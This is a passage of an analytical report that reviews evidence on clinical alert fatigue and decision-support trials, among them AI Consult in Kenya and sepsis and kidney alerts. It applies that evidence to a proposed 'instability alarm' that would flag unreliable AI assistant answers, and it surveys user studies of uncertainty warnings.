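The new version was clearly better, with a precision of 13% to 26%, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one at the same sensitivity. But most of its alerts were still wrong. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differed so much between health systems that a hospital could not safely copy another's.

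The result depends on how one counts alerts. If staff respond once per visit, they must assess four to eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they respond to every score above the threshold and look for sepsis in the next 12 hours, they must make 21 to 35 assessments per case. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but precision would remain low.

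These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had one. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of the total. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) also notes that Epic trains the new version on a standard definition of sepsis, the same one Wong, Currey and colleagues used to test it.

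An alert can also affect whether a patient counts as having sepsis. Under that definition, a patient has a suspected infection only if a doctor orders antibiotics and a test for infection. If an alert prompts those orders, a doubtful case may count as sepsis and the alert as correct. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

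An instability alarm could have a similar problem. A user who sees a flag is more likely to ask "Are you sure?", and the question itself can make the model change its answer. A developer who counted reversals in ordinary conversations would overestimate the alarm's precision. A shadow deployment would avoid this because users would not see the flags.

### Alarms at the bedside

Monitors in intensive care units sound far more alarms than prescribing software does. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 beds in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, most of which were silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

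Trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. The researchers did not check other types of alarm, though this figure is often quoted as if it covered all alarms. Brushing one's teeth can set off a false alarm.

Even a true alarm may need no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. An instability alarm could likewise be correct but useless if it flagged answers that change only in unimportant details, such as which film an assistant recommends when asked again.

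### Removing useless alerts

One way to reduce overload is to remove the alerts that clinicians always dismiss, but it is hard to decide which ones are safe to remove. In van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, doctors and hospital pharmacists considered whether their hospital could turn off 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts. Few could be turned off safely. When the level of seriousness was added to the alert text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts.

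Masud and colleagues looked for allergy alerts that a hospital could suppress automatically. At their hospital in Alabama, prescribers received 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 and overrode 98.9% of them. The drug itself was on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of cases. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts.

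This is plausible, but a patient who received a drug did not necessarily tolerate it, and the researchers did not check for reactions. They also suggest that prescribers may override alerts out of habit. If so, a patient may have received a drug repeatedly because nobody read the warnings. The data fit this explanation quite well. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. The override rate was also almost the same whether or not the patient had received the drug before (98.9% and 98.8%).

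Prescribers elsewhere seem to have been more selective about which alerts they accepted. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009), clinicians were far less likely to accept a drug interaction alert if the patient had already received the drug.

Suppression could also remove useful alerts. In the Alabama data, prescribers accepted 1,074 alerts, and in 718 of those cases the patient had received the drug before. Suppressing every alert for a previously received drug would remove 70% of all alerts, but also 67% of the accepted ones. It is unclear how many of those 718 decisions protected a patient.

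A hospital that removes irrelevant alerts might hope that clinicians will pay more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The share of alerts they accepted doubled, from 7% to 14%. But this could happen without any change in attention. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will still accept 70 of the remaining 500, or 14%. A better test of removing alerts is whether clinicians heed more of the important alerts than before.

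Correcting patient records can also reduce false alerts, though the errors often return. Légat and colleagues describe patients whose records listed a penicillin allergy despite a negative skin test. Staff again recorded an allergy without good reason for 20 of the 55 who returned to the hospital within a year.

Pruning should be easier for an instability alarm, because a developer can test the flagged questions automatically and raise the threshold for subjects where the answers nearly always stay the same. Experts would still have to decide which changes in the answers matter.

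### What carries over to assistants

The findings on repeated alerts probably apply to assistants. If a user asks five follow-up questions about the same two cold medicines, an alarm that checks each turn could show the same warning five times. A better alarm would warn once per subject, and again only if the risk rises, for example when the user mentions a third medicine or liver disease. Developers should also avoid marking minor uncertainties in the same reply as an important one, because extra alerts seem to make people less likely to act on any of them.

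The override rates in these studies don't carry over to AI assistants. A doctor who dismisses an allergy alert may know that the patient took the drug last month without trouble. Most users of AI assistants lack such knowledge of the subject they're asking about, which is often why they asked. They may dismiss a correct flag because the answer sounds confident, or abandon a correct answer because of a false alarm.

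Clinicians are also accountable for their decisions. Many systems require them to give a reason for an override, and a hospital can review the record if a patient comes to harm. These checks don't guarantee careful thought. Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often pick a meaningless reason to get past the alert. But nobody reviews the decisions of someone who ignores an assistant's warning at home, so there may be no colleague or pharmacist to catch a mistake.

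Most users would see far fewer warnings than clinicians do. Someone who asks ten questions a day would see about 500 flags a year from the sensitive alarm and 144 from the strict one, while a typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study received more than 5,000 alerts and reminders. Occasional users might see only a handful, which would give them less reason to tire of the flags but would also make it harder to learn how reliable the flags are.

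The hospital evidence applies most directly to clinicians who use assistants at work. An instability alarm would add to the alerts they already receive and could make them less likely to read a warning about a real allergy. A hospital that introduces one should therefore track how its staff respond to existing alerts and remove some of the less useful ones first.

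## Trials of clinical alerts, including alerts written by a language model

Override rates show how clinicians respond to alerts, but not whether the alerts help patients. To find that out, researchers compare similar patients treated with and without the alert. An alert can fail such a test because clinicians don't change their decisions or because the changes don't help patients.

These alerts check a clinician's decision or a patient's condition, not an assistant's own answer. The trials are therefore evidence about how people respond to alerts, but not about how often an instability alarm would be right. AI Consult, a tool used in Kenya, is the closest match because a language model writes its alerts.

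### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, software that checks an officer's work during the visit. Each time the officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of each kind of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

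| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

A red alert interrupts the officer, who can acknowledge it and change nothing. In a case from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), an officer had diagnosed tonsillitis and overlooked signs of anaemia in a blood test. AI Consult flagged the signs, and the officer added a diagnosis of anaemia. A probe's score alone could not have shown the officer what was missed.

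### Tuning the tiers

Penda's first version, in 2024, gave feedback only when the officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version ran automatically, so it could easily produce too many alerts.

In early tests, red alerts appeared whenever part of the patient's history was missing. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed how the officers worked too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because an officer needs these to choose tests and make a diagnosis. AI Consult also flagged children's records that had no blood pressure reading, although Penda doesn't routinely measure children's blood pressure.

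Penda corrected these problems mostly by rewriting the model's instructions and examples. A probe can't follow instructions, so a developer would have to retrain the probe or adjust its threshold for each subject.

Some of the excess alerts came from the software around the model. It treated acknowledging a red alert as leaving a field, which triggered another check of notes that the officer was still writing. This could produce a series of pop-ups about unfinished work. Penda changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a new check.

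The timing of alerts also mattered. Penda first tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Checking after each field was completed gave the officer time to reconsider, but only if the reply came quickly. Replies slowed once many officers were using the tool, and Penda had to rework the software to bring the average below three seconds. An assistant that flags an answer after the user has read it would have a similar problem with late alerts.

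The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell for lesser problems and the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick would be a bad idea for an instability alarm, because users could take it to mean the answer is right. In the worked example, the sensitive alarm leaves 860 turns unflagged, and about 37 of those answers are wrong.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

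From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's page lists 20,859 visits with AI Consult and the paper lists 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.

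A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main period, from March 1, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and treatment errors in about 57%.

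These high rates partly reflect a strict standard, and the doctors rating the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters didn't know which group a visit came from, so neither the strictness nor the disagreement explains the difference between the groups. But they saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

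The alert colours were informative but far from decisive. The table, which includes the silent alerts, shows how often the doctors found an error, by the final colour for each part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colour made no clear difference for tests. The doctors judged that a third of the treatments that ended with a green tick still contained an error.

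Showing the alerts was not enough to make clinicians act on them. In the first month, about 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the other. Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and by 13% afterwards. An assistant used at home would have no manager to coach its users.

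The study found no clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients (p = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

Running alerts silently raised an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. AI Consult had recorded several red alerts calling for a closer examination, but the clinician couldn't see them. A developer who runs an instability alarm silently should therefore decide in advance whether any flags are serious enough to act on.

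### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), researchers tested how almost the same tool affected patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and coming to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Six family doctors judged the cases without knowing which officers had used the tool.

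| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The adjusted result favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. This can happen when the two groups are spread differently across clinics. Suppose the tool lowers failures from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1.5% to 1% at another. The first clinic sees 1,000 patients with the tool and 400 without it, and the second sees 100 with it and 600 without it. The overall failure rate is then 2.8% with the tool and 2.5% without. The real groups were also uneven across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients had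 an officer with AI Consult and 401 had one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the estimate for each clinic was very uncertain.

The trial was sized to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could reliably detect only a very large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool leads to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a modest benefit is still possible.

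#### Good advice, partly followed

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them (49.4% definitely, 42.4% mostly) and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. It was neutral on the rest.

Advice can be safe and appropriate even if the officer's original plan was also acceptable, so the 91.8% doesn't measure the alerts' precision, which is the share that caught a real mistake.

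Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Since officers ignored only 232 alerts, they had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified cases. In most of these, they probably made one recommended change but left out another that mattered. A log that counted every change as a success would wrongly include such cases.

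If users of an assistant responded to flags at the same rates, they would respond fully to about 5 of the 26 wrong answers that the sensitive alarm flags, partly to 15 and not at all to 6. They might do worse, because an instability flag would lack the reason and specific action that each red alert included.

AI Consult could benefit from an instability alarm. In the 2025 study, one clinician complained that it kept changing its recommended approach to treatment. Some of those changes may have been proper responses to new notes, but others may have been reversals that nothing in the notes justified. An alarm could flag doubtful recommendations for rechecking before they reached the clinician.

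### Why better decisions may not show up in patients

The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they measured different things. The 2025 study counted errors in records, and the trial counted patients who did badly. The trial also found better-quality records with AI Consult. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Neither study found a clear difference in patient outcomes.

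Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore have only a small effect on outcomes. The figures fit this explanation, since more than half of visits had treatment errors but only about 2% had treatment failures. If failures fell by the same 13% as treatment errors, from 2.0% to 1.74%, a trial designed like this one would need about 130,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

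Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. In the 2025 study, patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted. Users of an assistant might similarly prefer a confident wrong answer to one with a warning.

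Another possibility is that the records improved more than the care did. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

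The trial also offered officers no extra incentive to use the tool, whereas the main results of the 2025 study came after weeks of coaching. The comparison group may have benefited from the tool too. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers without AI Consult had probably used it before and could have kept what they learned. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could exchange advice.

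The developer of an instability alarm could test within weeks whether its flags lead users to correct more answers. Showing that the flags reduce harm to users would take far longer, because most wrong answers have no serious consequence.

### Kidney alerts that changed care but not outcomes

Older trials have more often measured serious outcomes directly. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in six US hospitals of 6,030 adults whose kidneys had suddenly begun to fail. Software randomly chose which patients would trigger an alert to the staff treating them. According to the NHS's summary of the trial, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without one got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days. The relative risk was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13.

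The alerts changed care slightly. Physician's Weekly reports that doctors ordered more urine and blood tests and recorded the kidney problem more often. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without. This result covers only part of the trial and may be due to chance, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. Wilson says there is no clear explanation, but suggests in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) that doctors may have given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted.

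The alert may have brought no benefit partly because it identified a problem without making the right response obvious. But adding instructions is not always enough. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 patients that combined a kidney alert with recommended measures. Doctors diagnosed and treated the condition more often, but patients' kidneys did not recover better.

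A narrower alert had more success in a later trial. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts for patients taking a drug that could further damage their kidneys. Doctors stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022). A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence, but the change in prescribing was significant across the trial of more than 5,000 patients.

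Other evidence is similarly mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Kidney alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but they were associated with less worsening of the condition and with more dialysis.

Like the general kidney alert, a warning that an answer "may change if you ask again" leaves the user to work out what to do. For the two cold medicines, "check both boxes for acetaminophen or paracetamol" would be more useful. A probe couldn't write that message, but a second model could after the probe flagged the answer.

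### An alert that blocked the order

Unlike a red pop-up, a blocking alert stops the user from continuing in the ordinary way. Strom and colleagues tested one in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007 and published the results in 2010. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) summarises the trial. The alert essentially prevented clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause dangerous bleeding.

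The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the blocking alert or to the hospitals' usual practice. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians responded as desired to 57.2% of alerts in the blocking group and 13.5% in the usual-practice group.

The alert therefore changed decisions very effectively, but it also stopped some correct ones. Four patients in the blocking group went without a drug they needed, for up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None came to harm, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. The trial produced only 342 alerts across both groups, so more than 1% of the blocking alerts delayed necessary treatment.

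Measuring only the desired response would have made the alert look like a clear success. A developer testing an instability alarm should likewise count both the wrong answers that users avoid and the right answers that they abandon or receive late.

Blocking answers would be especially risky with an instability alarm, because about four in five of the sensitive alarm's flags are on correct answers. Some users can't wait, such as a parent whose child has swallowed tablets. In such a case, the assistant should immediately give the safest advice, to call a poison centre or emergency services, while it checks the rest of its answer.

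*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, nearly all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patient outcomes also found a benefit. However, studies with favourable results may be more likely to be published. The review also describes an alert that encouraged surgeons to stop preventive antibiotics sooner after heart operations, which led to more infections at the site of surgery.

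### Sepsis screening on hospital wards

The best evidence that an alert can save lives comes from a trial in Saudi Arabia. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) covered about 60,000 adult patients on 45 wards in five hospitals. The alert used a simple rule instead of a trained model, and fired when a patient met at least two of three criteria: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

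At first, the software recorded alerts on every ward without showing them. Every two months, the researchers switched on the alerts in five more wards, in random order, until all 45 had them. Each alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, according to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. The bedside nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge it.

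In Arabi and colleagues' trial, significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible. But because of the trial's design, most patients with visible alerts came later than those without, so anything else that changed over time could distort the comparison. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis adjusted for such changes.

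The alerts may also have caused harm. Dialysis, infections with *Clostridioides difficile* (a bacterium that can spread after antibiotic treatment) and emergency calls for cardiac arrest all became more common. Extra antibiotics could explain the infections, but the reason for the extra emergency calls is unclear.

The sepsis alert may have succeeded where the general kidney alert failed because sepsis has treatments that work better when started early. NEJM Journal Watch adds that the hospitals trained staff in how to respond. An instability alarm is likewise most useful when the user or the system can quickly find the right answer, for example on a medicine's label. It is less useful for a question about a rare disease that no available source answers.

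### Alarms that decline to judge

A model can also reduce false alarms by making no prediction in some cases. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate". A case may be unfamiliar because the patient is unusual or the record is wrong or incomplete.

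COMPOSER converts each patient's data into a list of numbers and compares it with two stored sets of examples, one with sepsis and one without. For each set, it calculates:

p = (stored examples at least as unusual as the new case) / (all stored examples in the set)

An example is unusual if its numbers point in a different direction from those of the others. If 3 of 100 stored examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, p is 0.03. COMPOSER gives a risk score only if p is above 0.05 for at least one of the sets.

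Shashikumar and colleagues tested the model on past records from two hospital systems, running it once for each hour of a patient's record. It gave no prediction for roughly 20% of the hours without sepsis and 8% of the hours shortly before sepsis began. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis received no prediction at any hour.

The table compares COMPOSER with a plain neural network at a hospital system that had supplied no training data.

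| | False alarms per patient per hour, plain network | False alarms per patient per hour, COMPOSER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.296 | 0.043 | 85% |
| Emergency department | 0.172 | 0.038 | 78% |

Abstaining probably doesn't explain all of COMPOSER's reduction in false alarms. In intensive care, COMPOSER made no prediction for about a quarter of the hours without sepsis and raised about 25 fewer false alarms per 100 hours than the plain network. Abstaining could explain the whole reduction only if nearly every skipped hour would otherwise have had a false alarm. COMPOSER also differed in other ways, such as giving less weight to old measurements.

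In intensive care, precision reportedly rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the false alarm rate. The plain network raised false alarms in 33% of the hours without sepsis, and only 2.9% of all hours came shortly before sepsis, so its precision couldn't have been above about 8% even if it had caught every case. The researchers may have counted alarms differently for precision and for the false alarm rate.

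Two emergency departments in San Diego later began using COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before its introduction with 1,152 afterwards. Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts per month, and in more than half of cases nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately. After a nurse responded, the software blocked further alerts about that patient for 8 or 12 hours.

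The study reports a 17% relative fall in deaths from sepsis, but more than half of this estimated benefit comes from a forecast. The death rate was 10.3% before COMPOSER and 9.5% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Boussina and colleagues' statistical model predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER, and the 17% fall is measured from that prediction. The estimated fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study did not randomly assign patients or measure harm to those without sepsis.

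It is also unclear what staff should do with an indeterminate case. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separating cases with too little data, for which a doctor could order more tests, from cases that are unusual in other ways. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a newer version that uses a language model to assess other possible diagnoses when COMPOSER's risk score falls in an uncertain range.

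An instability alarm would have an easier next step. If the activations for a question about two cold medicines looked unlike any in the probe's training data, the system could ignore the probe's score and ask the question several times. If the share of such unfamiliar questions rose from one week to the next, the developer would know to test the probe again, even if the number of alarms had not changed.

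## Experiments with people who see warnings about an AI's answer

A warning beside the answer about the two cold medicines could lead the user to trust the assistant less, judge the answer more accurately, check the medicine boxes, or end up with the right answer. Researchers have measured all four effects, and they don't always occur together. For example, a warning may lower trust without changing people's decisions.

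People need help judging answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. It measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If people feel 90% sure of 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap is 30 points. The error was much larger for people than for the models, partly because people were often very confident. The models' usual explanations did not help people judge which answers were likely to be right.

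### Trust and first impressions

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about snake plant care, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw no mark or only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence shown by a label, a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the answer.

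On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The same people's ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The confidence mark and the correctness of the answer therefore had similarly small effects on ratings.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of mark made no clear difference to trust. Among people who had seen a confidence mark, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. On average, trust fell further after a high-confidence mark than after a low-confidence one, so Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer cautious marks. But high-confidence marks had also made first impressions more favourable, so part of the larger fall may have just cancelled that boost. Someone asking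 about cold medicines usually isn't told whether the answer is right and has to act on the first impression.

A general warning can also lower trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations. People's belief that they were in the right was 0.08 lower with the banner, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 0.19 lower to 0.03 higher).

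Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but do not reliably reduce its influence. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the two effects are almost the same size. The interval also includes 0.15, the smallest effect of interest they had set in advance. In any case, unlike an instability mark, a banner that stays on screen throughout doesn't show people which replies to doubt.

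More detailed warnings lowered trust further. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of language models and others only a standard disclaimer. The cards lowered trust in the models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, but overall they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on the models. Compared with the disclaimer alone, the cards raised this confidence among people who knew more about AI and lowered it among those who least enjoyed analytical thinking.

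### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A useful mark should make people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people and eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a search assistant that was wrong on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). Participants could also use any other source.

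| | No doubt expressed | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the assistant's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Right answers accepted | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% |
| Own web search, as reported by participants | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Final answers correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered people's confidence in the assistant and raised their final accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. The split between right and wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis.

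Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so the expressions of doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People who saw first-person doubt still accepted fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones, presumably because they thought harder or looked things up. An alarm that flags wrong answers more often than right ones might help people more, if they react the same way.

Knowing that an AI is unsure is less useful to people who have no other way to judge its answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which showing an AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores improved medical diagnoses.

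### Checking

In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, also by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked online or read the chatbot's sources.

Expressions of doubt can prompt this kind of checking. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

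A more elaborate display can have the opposite effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded by how low a probability the model had assigned them.

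People who saw the diagram clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores. They also made fewer web searches (25% versus 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources, but their final accuracy was no higher.

The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%. Any alarm based on next-word probabilities could have the same effect, because a wrong answer may contain only one or two doubtful words, and the many unshaded ones may make it look reliable.

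A single score for the whole answer is the closest of the three to an instability mark. People who saw this score reported searching the web for 53% of wrong answers and 38% of right ones. People who saw no score also searched more often for wrong answers (57% versus 48%). The score may therefore have directed some searches, but it may have added little.

### Final accuracy and false warnings

None of Villavicencio and colleagues' displays clearly changed the share of final answers that were correct. The share was 66% without scores, 65% with either shaded words or the diagram, and 62% with a single score. With only 48 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain or loss. The scores were often overconfident, so they did not reliably identify wrong answers.

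Kim and colleagues found a gain, but half of their assistant's answers were wrong. Suppose instead that 6.3% were wrong, as in the worked example, and that people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. First-person doubt would then raise final accuracy from 85.0% to 87.5%. Only 0.9 points of this 2.5-point gain would come from people rejecting more wrong answers. The rest would come from people accepting slightly more right answers, an increase that may be due to chance.

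False warnings made people reject some right answers. The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

| | Right answers accepted, unhedged | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers accepted, unhedged | Wrong answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | 92.9% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal doubt | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

In the first-person group, hedging an answer cost 3.7 points if it was right and gained 8.4 points if it was wrong. Hedging therefore raises accuracy only if the share of hedged answers that are wrong is above:

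3.7 / (3.7 + 8.4) = 31%

For impersonal doubt, the break-even share is 43%. Only 19% of the sensitive alarm's flags mark a wrong answer, so at these rates the flags would make users lose right answers more often than they avoided wrong ones. For the strict alarm, the share is 39%, which is high enough for first-person doubt but not for impersonal doubt.

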